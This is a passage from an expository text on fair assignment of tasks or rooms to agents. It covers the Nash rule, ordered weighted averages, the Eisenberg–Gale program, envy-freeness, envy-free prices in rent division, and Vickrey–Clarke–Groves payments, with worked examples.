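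The most serious objection to the Nash rule is that it ignores how much is at stake for each agent. If two agents have the rows (200, 100) and (2, 1), one assignment gives the first agent 100 points less than its best task would, and the other gives the second agent 1 point less. Both products are 200, so the rule ranks the assignments equally. That is indefensible if the points are minutes saved for patients in danger. But it is reasonable if each agent has reported numbers on its own scale, because then nobody knows whether the first agent's 100 points are worth more than the second agent's single point. Rasheed and colleagues also cite a result by the economist Hervé Moulin that, under general technical conditions, the product is the only measure that satisfies many reasonable axioms of fairness.

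A designer who knows that some agents matter more can multiply the logarithms of those agents' values by larger weights, which is equivalent to raising each value to the power of its weight. Liu and colleagues weight tasks by importance in the same way, because the benefits in their model go to the tasks.

### Ordered weighted averages

An ordered weighted average sorts the agents' values from lowest to highest, multiplies each by the weight for its position, and adds the results. Equal weights give the total, and a single weight on the lowest value gives the max-min rule. Hastings and colleagues note that exponentially decreasing weights give leximin. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, A1 B3 C2 scores 3 × 4 + 2 × 5 + 1 × 10 = 32, and A1 B2 C3 scores 31.

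We can't put these weights into the table in advance, because an agent's weight depends on what the others get. A value of 5 has the middle weight in A1 B3 C2, where the other values are 4 and 10, but it has the largest weight if both other agents get more than 5. The weighted scores add up to 81 in the first group of three assignments and 76 in the second, so they fail the test used earlier for finishing times, and no table works. The Nash rule passes this test because the products multiply to 540,000 in each group.

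Julien Lesca, Michel Minoux and Patrice Perny proved that the problem is NP-hard when the weights never increase from worst-off to best-off. This means that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time (in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input size) unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Lesca, Minoux and Perny also showed that for any fixed number k of different weights, the running time is a power of n, but the power grows with k.

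Hastings and colleagues found a simpler proof of this second result, using an algorithm that runs the Hungarian method many times. The first step is to rewrite the score, in which the lowest value has weight 3, the next 2 and the highest 1, as the lowest value plus the sum of the two lowest plus the sum of all three. For A1 B3 C2, the score is 4 + 9 + 19 = 32.

The second step replaces the sorted sums with sums that need no sorting. For a chosen cap ρ, it lowers every agent's value above ρ to ρ, adds up the results and subtracts (n − ℓ)ρ. The result never exceeds the sum of the ℓ lowest values, and it equals that sum when ρ is the ℓ-th lowest value. With caps of 4, 5 and 10, each preference p becomes min(p, 4) + min(p, 5) + min(p, 10), so 10 becomes 19, 5 becomes 14 and 4 becomes 12. The Hungarian method can maximise the total of these numbers because each one depends only on its own pair.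 A1 B3 C2 totals 45, and subtracting 2 × 4 + 1 × 5 = 13 gives its true score of 32. For A1 B2 C3, the same calculation gives 27, which is below its true score of 31.

Nobody knows the right caps beforehand, so the algorithm tries every combination of numbers from the table as caps and keeps the assignment with the highest true score. Some combination matches the values in the best assignment, and with those caps no other assignment can score higher than it.

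The running time of this search depends on k. The cap for the full total can always be the highest number in the table, which leaves k − 1 caps to try. For a hundred agents and two different weights, the search needs up to 10,000 runs of the Hungarian method. If each run takes n³ operations, this takes up to about ten seconds at a billion operations a second. Three weights take up to 14 hours, and four take up to about five years. A planner can therefore give extra weight to the worst-off tenth of a team, but can't practically give every position a separate weight.

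An earlier version by Hastings and colleagues made the stronger claim that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable. In that case k could multiply the running time by a large factor, but the power of n would be the same for every k. The corrected version withdraws this claim, and the question is still open.

Many comparisons don't depend on the exact weights. For each assignment, take the lowest value, the sum of the two lowest, and so on up to the total. If each of these sums is at least as high for one assignment as for another, every ordered weighted average with non-increasing weights ranks the first at least as high. Economists call this Lorenz dominance. A1 B3 C2, with sums of 4, 9 and 19, dominates A3 B2 C1, with 2, 7 and 16. But A1 B2 C3 has 1, 10 and 20, and A3 B1 C2 has 5, 10 and 15, so none of the three leading assignments dominates another. In *Infinite order Lorenz dominance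 for fair multiagent optimization*, Golden and Perny (2010) studied a refinement of this comparison. They reformulated the problem of assigning papers to reviewers and solved cases of it with standard linear-programming software.

Critics can object that, under ordered weights, an agent who isn't affected by a decision can still change it. With weights of 5, 4 and 1, A1 B2 C3 beats A1 B3 C2 by 51 to 50. A takes task 1 in both assignments, yet if A valued it at 0 instead of 10, A1 B3 C2 would win by 21 to 13. This happens because A's value affects where B and C rank, and therefore their weights. Under the utilitarian and Nash rules, A's term is the same on both sides and cancels out. Someone who cares about inequality itself can accept A's influence, because how B and C compare with A then matters. But if the only concern is how badly off each agent is, there is more reason to use a sum of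 separate terms, which is also much easier to maximise.

### The Eisenberg–Gale program

The Nash rule has a close relative in economics. In 1959 Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale published a program for markets in divisible goods that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the buyers' utilities. Hosseini and Vazirani (2021), in *Nash-Bargaining-Based Models for Matching Markets*, study a version in which every agent receives one unit in total. With x_ij as the share of task j that goes to agent i, it maximises

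Σ_i log( Σ_j p_ij x_ij ),

where the shares are nonnegative and add up to 1 in every row and every column.

This program lets an agent hold half of one task and half of another, and the logarithm of such a mixture is higher than the same mixture of the logarithms. The program therefore differs from the Hungarian method applied to logarithms, though the two are easy to confuse. Liu and colleagues conclude that the program is "linear in disguise" because, they write, every table of shares allowed by its constraints has exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column, but that is true only if the shares must be whole.

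Suppose two agents both value the first task at 4 and the second at 1. Giving each agent one whole task yields values of 4 and 1, for a product of 4. If they split each task equally, both get 2.5, and the product is 6.25. By Birkhoff's theorem, fractional shares are an average of whole assignments. Their total value therefore can't exceed that of the best whole assignment, but the product of the agents' averaged values can be higher than the product under any whole assignment.

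This also happens in the running example. With the best shares, A keeps task 1, B gets 22.5 percent of task 2 and 77.5 percent of task 3, and C gets the rest. The agents' values are 10, 5.125 and 4.1, and their product is about 210, compared with 200 for the best assignment of whole tasks. The Hungarian method applied to logarithms is the right procedure for robots that must each take one whole task, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but its answer shouldn't be described as the solution of the Eisenberg–Gale program.

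The Hungarian method can still solve the fractional program if we run it repeatedly. We start from some assignment, such as A1 B3 C2, and divide each agent's row by the value that agent currently gets. The table becomes (1, 0.6, 0.5), (1.25, 2.25, 1) and (0.4, 1, 0.2). The current assignment always totals n in such a table, here 3. The Hungarian method finds A1 B2 C3, which totals 3.45, so mixing in some of it will raise the product. The best mixture is 22.5 percent A1 B2 C3 and 77.5 percent A1 B3 C2. When we divide the original rows by the new values, no assignment totals more than 3, which proves that these shares are optimal.

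This is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. Hosseini and Vazirani use the auction algorithm to find the best assignment at each step, and report solving problems with up to 20,000 agents in minutes. Their solution guarantees each agent at least half of what it would get from an equal share of every task. For the two agents with the row (4, 1), that is at least 1.25 each, which they cannot both get if tasks are assigned whole. The shares may be shares of time or chances in a lottery, although after a lottery one of the two agents still ends up with 1.

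### Changing the scale

The rules depend on different information about the agents' scales:

| Change to the table | Utilitarian | Nash | Max-min and leximin | Ordered weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply one row by a positive number | can change | no effect | can change | can change |
| Add a constant to one row | no effect | can change | can change | can change |
| Add a constant to every number | no effect | can change | no effect | no effect |
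| Apply one increasing curve to every number | can change | can change | no effect | can change |

Multiplying C's row by 10 multiplies every product by 10, so the Nash rule still chooses A1 B3 C2. The max-min rule switches to A1 B2 C3, where the values become 10, 9 and 10. Adding 10 to each entry in C's row, instead of multiplying, makes both rules switch to A1 B2 C3. The Nash rule switches because C's proportional gain from the trade is now small. The product for A1 B2 C3 is 10 × 9 × 11 = 990, compared with 10 × 4 × 15 = 600 for A1 B3 C2.

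The max-min rule requires knowing which of two agents is worse off, but not by how much. The utilitarian rule requires comparing the sizes of agents' gains, but not how well off they are to begin with. The Nash rule requires a meaningful zero for each agent, but no common unit. Someone who finds it easier to tell who is worse off than to compare gains therefore has a reason to prefer max-min, whether or not they think the worst-off should have priority.

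The zero in the Nash rule represents a disagreement value. In John Nash's bargaining problem, this is what a player gets if there is no deal, and the solution maximises the product of the players' gains above their disagreement values. Hosseini and Vazirani list the four conditions that only this solution meets: it must be Pareto efficient, treat the players symmetrically, follow any rescaling of a player's utilities, and stay the same when options that weren't chosen disappear. If we add 10 to C's row and also raise C's disagreement value by 10, the choice stays the same. It changed above because the disagreement value stayed at zero.

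Nash's theorem assumes that the players can mix their options, so it supports the Eisenberg–Gale shares more directly than the rule for whole assignments. If two agents have identical rows (4, 1), either whole assignment gives one agent 4 and the other 1, so the only symmetric solution is to share the tasks.

Zero has no finite logarithm, so the Nash rule is hard to apply when some pairs are worth zero. If at least one assignment gives every agent a positive value, forbidding the pairs worth zero solves the problem. If every assignment includes such a pair, every product is zero and all assignments tie. Liu and colleagues add a small number ε to each value before taking logarithms. When ε is tiny, this maximises first the number of agents who get a positive value and then the product of the positive values.

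The protection is limited if ε isn't small enough. With the rows (M, 1) and (1, 0), the original Nash rule gives each agent a value of 1 for every M. With ε added, the rule leaves the second agent with nothing once M exceeds 1/ε + 2, which is 1,002 for ε = 0.001.

Negative values are worse, because two of them multiply to a positive number. An assignment that harms two agents by 5 and 4 would score 20. Subtracting costs from a large constant W makes all the numbers positive, but W then affects which assignment is chosen. In the running example, adding any constant above 11 to every preference makes the Nash rule choose A1 B2 C3, as the utilitarian rule does. A larger constant shrinks the proportional differences between the agents, which brings the rule closer to maximising the sum. The other rules accept zeros and negative numbers without adjustment.

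### The price of fairness

The price of fairness is the share of the highest possible total that is lost under a rule. In the running example, it is 25 percent for max-min and leximin and 5 percent for the Nash rule and the ordered weights.

Researchers usually measure the welfare a rule loses by its worst case over all tables. Lim and colleagues use the ratio of the highest welfare to the highest welfare that the fairness requirement allows. In the earlier example with rows (M, 1) and (1, 0) and M above 2, max-min and the Nash rule both give a total of 2 instead of M. The ratio is M/2, which grows without limit as M increases. The loss as a share of the highest total is 1 − 2/M, or 99 percent for M = 200.

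This worst case relies on one agent having much larger numbers than the other. Suppose we first scale every row so that its highest number is 1. As shown earlier, at least one agent holds its favourite task in any Pareto-efficient assignment, so the total is at least 1 if no value is negative. No total can exceed n, so the price of fairness is then at most 1 − 1/n for any rule that chooses efficient assignments. This bound is 50 percent for two agents but 99 percent for a hundred. Worst cases like these are a poor guide to typical losses, which researchers measure in simulations.

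We can also measure how much the utilitarian rule loses on the lowest value and the product. In the running example, it gives C a value of 1 when everyone could have at least 5, so the lowest value is 80 percent below the best possible. The product is 55 percent below its maximum. For the rows (M, 1) and (1, 0) with M above 2, the utilitarian rule reduces both the lowest value and the product to 0. Reporting only the price of fairness makes the total look like the neutral standard and fairness like a departure from it.

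### Several items per agent

The Nash rule is easy to compute only because each agent takes one task. If agents can receive several items and value a bundle at the sum of its items' values, the utilitarian rule becomes trivial, since each item goes to the agent who values it most. The Nash rule, however, becomes hard to compute, because the logarithm of an agent's total value doesn't split into a separate term for each item. This is also why the Eisenberg–Gale program differs from the Hungarian method on logarithms.

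The difficulty arises even when two agents have identical values. Suppose both value five items at 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. The two agents' totals always add up to 30, so their product is highest when the split is as equal as possible. Giving each item in turn, from the largest down, to the agent with the lower total so far produces totals of 17 and 13, for a product of 221. The best split is 8 + 7 against 6 + 5 + 4, for a product of 225. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums is NP-hard, and the same difficulty applies to the max-min rule.

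Aggarwal, Vaish and Yadav (2026), in *Easier, but Not Easy*, report that the best known fast algorithm guarantees about 69 percent of the highest possible geometric mean, and that no fast algorithm can guarantee arbitrarily close to 100 percent unless P = NP. For agents who value each item more than all lower-ranked items together, they raise the guarantee to nearly 71 percent. Finding the exact optimum remains NP-hard even if all these agents rank the items in the same order. A natural shortcut is to give each agent one item from its top n by the Nash rule and then hand out the rest. This guarantees these agents at least half of the optimum, but it can't guarantee more than about 71 percent.

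Lim and colleagues show that the difficulty disappears if there are no more items than agents. With n items and n agents, any allocation with a positive product must give each agent exactly one item, so the Nash rule produces a one-to-one assignment even when this isn't required. In the running example, by contrast, the utilitarian rule without the one-to-one condition would give A tasks 1 and 3, B task 2, and C nothing, for a total of 24.

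## Envy, and how prices can remove it

The rules so far combine or compare different agents' values, but a test for envy looks at each agent's row separately. Agent i envies agent j if i's row has a higher number for j's task than for i's own, and an assignment is envy-free if no agent envies another. The test needs only each agent's ranking of the tasks, which doesn't change when its row is stretched or shifted, so the agents' values don't need a common scale.

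Envy is different from inequality. The assignment A3 B1 C2 gives everyone 5, but A values task 1 at 10 and task 2 at 6, so it envies both B and C. B also envies C. The utilitarian assignment A1 B2 C3 is much less equal, but only C envies anyone.

### When everyone can have a favourite

When there are as many agents as tasks, every task is assigned, so an agent who doesn't get a favourite task envies whoever does. An envy-free assignment therefore exists only if all the agents can have a favourite at once, as Gan, Suksompong and Voudouris (2019) observe in *Envy-Freeness in House Allocation Problems*. In the running example, B and C both like task 2 best, so every assignment leaves at least one of them envious.

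If every agent can have a favourite task, each gets the highest number in its row, so the assignment also has the highest total. Without payments or spare tasks, then, an envy-free assignment always satisfies the utilitarian rule, but one rarely exists. If each agent's favourite is equally likely to be any task, independently of the others, the chance that all n favourites differ is n!/nⁿ, which is 22 percent for three agents and about 0.04 percent for ten.

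Spare tasks help because a task that nobody holds causes no envy. Suppose two agents have the same favourite among three tasks but different second choices. Leaving the favourite undone and giving each agent its second choice removes all envy. The algorithm of Gan and colleagues extends this idea by looking for an assignment that gives every agent a favourite. If there is none, it finds a smallest possible group of agents with fewer favourites between them than members, deletes those favourites and tries again with the remaining tasks. No envy-free assignment can use a deleted task, so the algorithm finds an envy-free assignment whenever one exists. For a large number n of agents with random rankings, one almost certainly exists once the number of tasks exceeds about 2.72 · n ln n, or roughly 1,250 for a hundred agents.

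The drawback is that this wastes good options. In the example with two agents, giving the favourite to one of them would make that agent better off and leave the other's task unchanged, so the envy-free assignment isn't Pareto efficient. In *Fair Societies*, Hosseini and colleagues describe five agents and eight houses, with all five agents envious at first. A reshuffle removes all the envy by emptying the three houses that everyone likes best. Two agents move to a house they like better and three to one they like less. Philosophers call this levelling down. It is hard to defend when the empty houses could have helped someone, and harder when the "houses" are tasks that somebody needs done.

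### Fewer envious agents

A planner who can't remove all envy can try to minimise the number of envious agents. Kamiyama, Manurangsi and Suksompong (2021) explain in *On the Complexity of Fair House Allocation* that this is easy when there are as many tasks as agents, because it means giving as many agents as possible a favourite. The Hungarian method does this if we put 1 in the table for each agent's favourites and 0 elsewhere. In the running example, A1 B2 C3 and A1 B3 C2 each leave one agent envious, so counting envious agents doesn't settle who should get task 2.

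With spare tasks, the problem becomes NP-hard, even if every value is 0 or 1. Kamiyama and colleagues also show that, under a stronger but widely used conjecture, no fast algorithm can guarantee much more than the trivial result of one envy-free agent.

Hosseini, Kumar and Roy (2024) prove in *The Degree of Fairness in Efficient House Allocation* that the problem becomes easy again if the planner considers only assignments with the highest total. In such an assignment, an agent can't prefer a spare task to its own, since moving there would raise the total, so any task it prefers is held by another agent. An agent is therefore envious exactly when it doesn't get one of its favourite tasks, which depends only on its own task. If the preferences are whole numbers, we can add a bonus of 1/(n + 1) to each agent's favourites and run the Hungarian method. The bonuses add up to less than 1, so they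 only break ties between assignments with the highest total. The same problem is NP-hard for max-min assignments, because they can leave an agent's favourite unused, and whether the agent is envious then depends on which tasks the others take.

The number of envious agents doesn't measure how strong their envy is. Hosseini, Kumar and Roy give an example with two assignments that share the highest total of 15. One has three envious agents and the other has one, but the total envy is 5 points in both. In the running example, C's envy under A1 B2 C3 is 1 point towards A and 4 towards B, while B's envy under A1 B3 C2 is 1 point towards A and 5 towards C. Comparing C's total of 5 with B's total of 6 requires a common scale, which the simple test for envy doesn't need.

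We could also ignore envy that other agents don't endorse. *Fair in the Eyes of Others* (2019) counts an agent's envy only if enough agents agree that the other task is better, and finds the best assignment by this measure in about n³ log n steps. With ten agents and random preferences, envy that everyone endorses is already unlikely. But when agents have similar tastes, ignoring unendorsed envy makes little difference. All three agents in the running example rank task 3 last, so everyone endorses the envy of whoever gets it.

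### Rawlsian equity

Ekici and colleagues count envy as justified only when the envious agent has the stronger claim to the other's task. As described earlier, the stronger claim belongs to whoever ranks the task lower, and a fixed order for each task settles ties. They call justified envy Rawlsian envy, and an assignment without any Rawlsian equitable, after the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the least advantaged. Leximin also gives them priority, but an agent checking a leximin assignment must compare whole assignments, whereas an agent checking for Rawlsian envy needs to look at only one other agent at a time.

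A Rawlsian equitable assignment always exists, and deferred acceptance, a procedure David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, finds one. Each agent applies for its favourite task. The procedure provisionally gives each task to the applicant with the strongest claim and rejects the others, who apply for their next choices. This continues until no one is rejected. If an agent ends up preferring another agent's task, it must have applied for that task and lost it to someone with a stronger claim. After that, the task can only pass to agents with even stronger claims, so the envy isn't justified.

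In the running example, A ranks the tasks 1, 2, 3, while B and C rank them 2, 1, 3. Suppose B wins all ties with C.

| Application | Result |
|---|---|
| A for task 1, B and C for task 2 | A holds task 1, B holds task 2 by the tie-break |
| C for task 1 | C ranks it second and A first, so C takes it from A |
| A for task 2 | A ranks it second and B first, so A takes it from B |
| B for task 1 | B and C both rank it second, so B takes it by the tie-break |
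| C for task 3 | C holds task 3 |

The result is A2 B1 C3, with values of 6, 5 and 1. Its total of 12 is the lowest possible, and the price of fairness is 40 percent. A1 B2 C3 would give A and B four more points each and leave C with task 3. C would then have a justified complaint about A having task 1, but acting on it sets off a chain of moves that hurts A and B and returns C to task 3. If C wins the ties instead, the result is A2 B3 C1, which also totals 12, and A1 B3 C2 would be better for A and C and no worse for B.

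A different procedure couldn't produce an efficient equitable assignment here, because deferred acceptance already gives every agent the best task it can have in any Rawlsian equitable assignment. When its result is inefficient, so is every other equitable assignment. Ekici and colleagues propose a repair based on earlier work by Onur Kesten. It lets agents keep any task that nobody else prefers to their own, removes those agents and their tasks, and runs deferred acceptance again for the rest with the same claims. In the running example, C keeps task 3 and the rerun gives A1 B2 C3. If C wins the ties, B keeps task 3 and the rerun gives A1 B3 C2. The repaired result is always Pareto efficient and at least as good for everyone as any equitable assignment, but in this example only the tie-break decides whether B or C gets task 2.

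Agents can also gain by misreporting under Rawlsian equity. Suppose three agents all rank tasks a, b and c in that order, and ties favour agent 1, then 2, then 3. Agent 2 gets b if everyone reports truthfully. If it pretends to prefer b to a, its claim to a becomes stronger than the others', and it gets a, its true first choice. Ekici and colleagues use this example to prove that no rule can be both Rawlsian equitable and strategy-proof. Their criterion makes most sense for assigning goods like dormitory rooms, where the planner has only rankings and no resident has earned a better room. A planner with comparable numbers has little reason to ignore them and accept such losses.

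### Payments and the two welfare theorems

Payments can remove envy without wasting anything. Suppose each task j has a price q_j and agent i's utility from it is p_ij − q_j, so p_ij must be an amount of money. Economists call such utilities quasi-linear. A negative price means that the agent receives money for doing the task. An outcome consists of an assignment and a price for every task, and it is envy-free if no agent would prefer another task at that task's price.

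Two results connect these outcomes with the highest total. *Fair Rent Division* (Gangam, Taherijam and Vazirani, 2025) calls these results the first and second welfare theorems.

**The first theorem is that every envy-free outcome has the highest total preference.** In an envy-free outcome, each agent's utility is at least what it would get from its task in any other assignment at the same prices. When we add these inequalities for all n agents, both sides subtract the same sum of prices, because each assignment includes every task once. The prices cancel, so the total preference of the envy-free outcome is at least as high as that of the other assignment.

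**The second theorem is that envy-free prices support every assignment with the highest total.** Suppose the other assignment also has the highest total. The two sides of the added inequality are then equal, so none of the n inequalities can be strict, because no other could make up the difference. Each agent therefore gets the same utility from either assignment. This was the most it could get at these prices, so the other assignment is also envy-free at them.

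The theorems don't show that envy-free prices exist, but the Hungarian method does. Its potentials satisfy u_i + v_j ≥ p_ij for every pair, with equality for the assigned pairs. If we use the v_j as prices, agent i gets exactly u_i from its own task, and p_ij − v_j, which is at most u_i, from any other. In the running example the final potentials were v = (1, 4, 0), and the agents' utilities at these prices are:

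| | Task 1 at price 1 | Task 2 at price 4 | Task 3 at price 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **9** | 2 | 5 |
| B | 4 | **5** | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | **1** |

C is indifferent between all three tasks, so it no longer envies B, who pays 4 for task 2.

No prices can remove the envy in A1 B3 C2, the assignment the Nash rule selects. B would want to swap with C unless task 2 cost at least 5 more than task 3, and C would want to swap with B unless task 2 cost at most 4 more. Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah proved that, in general, payments can remove the envy in an assignment if and only if no reshuffling of the same tasks has a higher total. *The Complexity of Minimizing Subsidies in Envy-Free House Allocation* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on this theorem.

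This gives the utilitarian rule a defence that doesn't rely on adding up different people's welfare. Agents who insist on an envy-free outcome with payments must accept an assignment with the highest total, even if none of them cares about the total. But the defence applies only if the payments are made. Without them, the assignment A1 B2 C3 still leaves C envious.

### The assignment game

The same potentials also describe a bargain between agents and task owners. In the assignment game, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1971, every task has an owner, and an agent and an owner who work together divide the p_ij they produce. A division of the highest total is in the core if no group could do better by working on its own. Only agent-owner pairs need to be checked, so the core consists of the nonnegative divisions of that total with u_i + v_j ≥ p_ij for every agent i and owner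 j. For example, C and the owner of task 2 could produce 5 together, but they already receive 1 and 4, so they would gain nothing by leaving.

Only an assignment with the highest total can support a core division. *Fairness-Stability Trade-offs in Many-to-One Matching* (Qin, 2026) measures how far other assignments fall short in a market where each firm employs several workers. If a fairness requirement lowers the total to some share of the maximum, no wages can guarantee every group more than that share of what it could produce by itself. Qin notes that the payments may be a central platform's internal prices instead of actual wages.

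### Choosing among envy-free prices

The prices (1, 4, 0) collect 5 from the agents. If the agents pay only one another, the prices must add up to zero, which we can achieve by subtracting 5/3 from each. Subtracting the same amount from every price creates no envy. But other envy-free prices exist, and they divide the benefits differently:

| Prices before balancing | Balanced prices | Utilities of A, B, C |
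|---|---|---|
| (1, 4, 0) | (−2/3, 7/3, −5/3) | 10 2/3, 6 2/3, 2 2/3 |
| (4, 4, 0) | (4/3, 4/3, −8/3) | 8 2/3, 7 2/3, 3 2/3 |
| (5, 5, 0) | (5/3, 5/3, −10/3) | 8 1/3, 7 1/3, 4 1/3 |

The total is 20 in every row. C's balanced utility is 1 plus a third of the sum of two price gaps, one between tasks 1 and 3 and the other between tasks 2 and 3. If either gap exceeded 5, A or B would prefer task 3, so the last row is the best envy-free outcome for C, the worst-off agent. In that row, A and B each pay 5/3, and C receives 10/3. The potentials from the worked run of the Hungarian method are the worst envy-free prices for C. A planner who uses whatever potentials the software returns may therefore treat someone badly without meaning to.

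Envy-freeness limits how much the agents can share. Dividing the 20 points equally would give each agent 6 2/3, but C would receive 5 2/3 for doing task 3, and A would envy C. The max-min assignment A3 B1 C2 gives C 5 without payments, which is more than 4 1/3, but it lowers the total by five points. Someone who cares only about the worst-off agent's final utility therefore has a reason to reject envy-freeness even when payments are available.

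If no agent may pay, an outside sponsor can provide the money. Dai and colleagues describe the smallest payments that work. Each agent must receive the largest total envy along any chain of agents that starts with it, counting a preference for one's own task as negative envy. In A1 B2 C3, C envies B by 4, no chain has a larger total, and A and B need nothing, so paying C 4 removes all envy. According to *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (2022), the sponsor never needs more than n − 1 times the largest value, which is 20 here. The sponsor needs that much when all the agents value the same task highly and the rest at zero. With spare tasks, finding the smallest subsidy is NP-hard even for values of 0 and 1, because the subsidy depends on which tasks remain undone.

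### Dividing the rent

Housemates must assign rooms and divide a fixed rent. This is the problem above with an equal share of the rent added to each balanced price. Gal, Mash and colleagues studied it in *Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?*, using data from Spliddit, a not-for-profit website that calculates fair divisions. Each user reports how much each room is worth to them, and these values must add up to the total rent.

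Their method first finds an assignment with the highest total. It then uses a linear program to find the maximin solution, which is the set of envy-free prices that is best for the worst-off housemate. By the second theorem, it doesn't matter which highest-total assignment the first step returns.

Envy-free prices can still leave some housemates much better off than others. Suppose three housemates each value a different room at the full rent of $3 and the other rooms at nothing. Charging one of them $3 and the others nothing is envy-free, because the one who pays would gain nothing by moving to a room they consider worthless. The maximin solution charges each of them $1. Gal and colleagues proved that the maximin solution also has the smallest possible gap between the best-off and worst-off housemates, but envy-free prices with the smallest gap aren't always maximin. In one real case with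 a rent of $2,935, two sets of envy-free prices both produced the smallest gap, $364, but the worst-off housemate's benefit was about $414 under one and $292 under the other.

To see how much the choice of prices matters, the researchers selected 1,358 cases that users had submitted in 2015 and analysed the 1,303 with two, three or four housemates. They compared the maximin solution with an arbitrary envy-free one. On average, the maximin solution reduced the gap between the best-off and worst-off housemates by 9 percent of the total rent and raised the worst-off housemate's benefit by 4 percent of the rent. Both measures improved in more than 90 percent of cases. A comparison with the algorithm that Spliddit had used until April 2015 gave similar results.

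They then emailed 344 users and offered them $10 to take part in a study, and 46 accepted. Each participant saw both solutions for their own apartment in random order. The room assignment was the same in both, and only the prices could differ. To protect privacy, the researchers changed the other housemates' names and altered their values by up to 15 percent. Participants rated each solution from 1 to 5:

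| | Arbitrary envy-free prices | Maximin prices |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness with one's own room and rent | 3.19 | 4.27 |
| Fairness of the outcome for the others | 2.82 | 4.15 |

The differences were statistically significant for apartments of every size. In one case, the arbitrary prices left a participant with a benefit of $21 while the others got $186 and $825. The participant commented, "It looks like I am overpaying." Under the maximin prices, everyone's benefit was $344.

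This is good evidence that people notice differences between envy-free outcomes, and the real apartments make it more convincing than a laboratory game. But only 13 percent of the invited users took part, and the display showed everyone's benefit in dollars, which may have drawn attention to inequality. The study also can't show how much people value envy-freeness itself, because both solutions had it. It didn't test whether people would accept a lower total benefit for a more equal assignment, since the room assignments never changed.

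Users might also lie about their values. *Multi-Apartment Rent Division* (2024) notes that no envy-free method is strategy-proof, even for one apartment. Gal and colleagues reply that Spliddit's users enter their values without seeing one another's, and that most don't know how the algorithm works. This is less reassuring for companies whose software agents can learn to exploit a rule. *Expressive mechanisms for equitable rent division on a budget* (2019) cites a more general reply, that if the housemates know one another well, the outcomes of their strategic reports are exactly those that are envy-free by their true preferences.

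### Budgets and the value of money

Some agents can't pay the envy-free price. In the running example, B pays at least 1 under any balanced envy-free prices, because C also wants task 2. If B has no money, no such outcome exists. *A polynomial algorithm for maxmin and minmax envy-free rent division* (Velez, 2020) reports that earlier researchers had identified budgets as Spliddit's main shortcoming from users' feedback. Gangam and colleagues let each housemate set a separate limit for each room, and let landlords set minimum and maximum rents. Their algorithms find envy-free rents within these limits or prove that there are none. If there are none, the housemates must still decide who gets which room.

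A related objection is that a dollar doesn't always matter equally, even to the same person. Someone who has to borrow to pay the rent loses more from each extra dollar. Velez models this with a soft budget b. A room worth v at rent r gives the tenant a utility of v − r − ρ · max(0, r − b), so each dollar of rent above the budget lowers the tenant's utility by 1 + ρ instead of 1.

The first welfare theorem can then fail, because the prices no longer cancel. Suppose B's budget is 0 and its ρ is 1, so each unit it pays counts double. Under A1 B3 C2, let C pay 2 to B, so that the prices are (0, 2, −2). B gets 4 + 2 = 6 from task 3 and would get 9 − 4 = 5 from task 2. C gets 3 from either task, and A still prefers task 1. The outcome is envy-free, although its total preference is 19 and the highest possible is 20. An envy-free outcome is therefore guaranteed to have the highest total only when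 money has a constant value to each agent.

Envy-free outcomes still exist with soft budgets, and Velez shows how to find the one that is best for the worst-off tenant. The method starts from a rent so high that everyone exceeds their budget, then lowers it in steps. Part of the method is again to find the assignment with the highest total, but here the total is the sum of the logarithms of how much each tenant gains per dollar of rent reduction. An older method by Francis Su needs no formula for utility. Tenants are repeatedly asked which room they would choose at given prices, and the only assumption is that they prefer a free room to one that costs money. This method requires many questions and can't select the fairest envy-free outcome.

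None of these methods helps if the agents have no money or if paying would defeat the purpose. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* observes that payments often conflict with the motivation for fair division. A city that allocates public housing doesn't want the poorest families to accept the worst apartments in exchange for cash, and their stated values would partly reflect how little they can afford. Internal credits could replace money, but they compensate an agent only if it can later spend them on something it wants. For robots that belong to one owner, the prices help calculate the assignment, but paying a robot benefits nobody. If the numbers measure benefits to patients or customers, any compensation has to go to those people, and money may not make up for a late ambulance.

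## Lotteries and honest reporting

The envy-free prices above depend on the agents' true numbers, and agents who supply their own numbers may have reason to lie. In the running example, the utilitarian rule gives C task 3, which is worth 1 to C. If C reports 7 for task 2 instead of the true 5, A1 B3 C2 appears to total 21, more than A1 B2 C3, so C gets task 2 and the true total falls from 20 to 19. Any report above 6 for task 2 has this effect.

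B can respond by exaggerating its own 9. If the planner caps reports at 10, B and C may both end up reporting 10 for task 2 and 0 for everything else. Their rows are then identical, so the planner can't tell who values task 2 more. Normalising each row to add up to 1 doesn't prevent exaggeration. Honest reports then give task 2 to C, but B can win it back by reporting 1 for task 2 and 0 for everything else.

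*The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) describes a procedure that Harvard College adopted in 1977 for assigning students to residential houses. The college filled each house with the students who had listed it first, using a lottery when there were too many, and only then turned to second choices. This gives as many students as possible the house they list first. But a student whose favourite was popular could do better by listing a less popular house first, and administrators believed that many students did so.

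### Payments that remove the gain

If agents can pay, the planner can charge each one for the loss it causes the others. This is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, after the three economists who developed it. An agent pays the highest total the others could reach without it, minus what they get in the chosen assignment. With honest reports, the payments are:

| Agent | Others' best total without it | Others' total in A1 B2 C3 | Payment | Value minus payment |
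|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 15 | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 19 | 19 | 0 | 1 |

If C reports 7 for task 2, the others get 10 + 4 = 14 instead of the 19 they could get without C. C therefore pays the difference of 5 for a task worth 5 to it, whereas it would have gained a surplus of 1 by reporting honestly.

The same reasoning works for any table. An agent's surplus is its true value plus the others' reported total, minus the best reported total the others could reach without it. The agent's report can't change the amount subtracted. The planner maximises the agent's reported value plus the others' reported total, so an honest report makes the planner maximise the agent's surplus.

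The payments 1, 4 and 0 are also the task potentials from the worked run of the Hungarian method. Leonard (1983) showed in *Elicitation of Honest Preferences for the Assignment of Individuals to Positions* that in assignment problems these payments are the lowest nonnegative envy-free prices. The method reaches these prices if it starts with every v_j at 0 and follows the steps given earlier, so the planner needs no extra runs.

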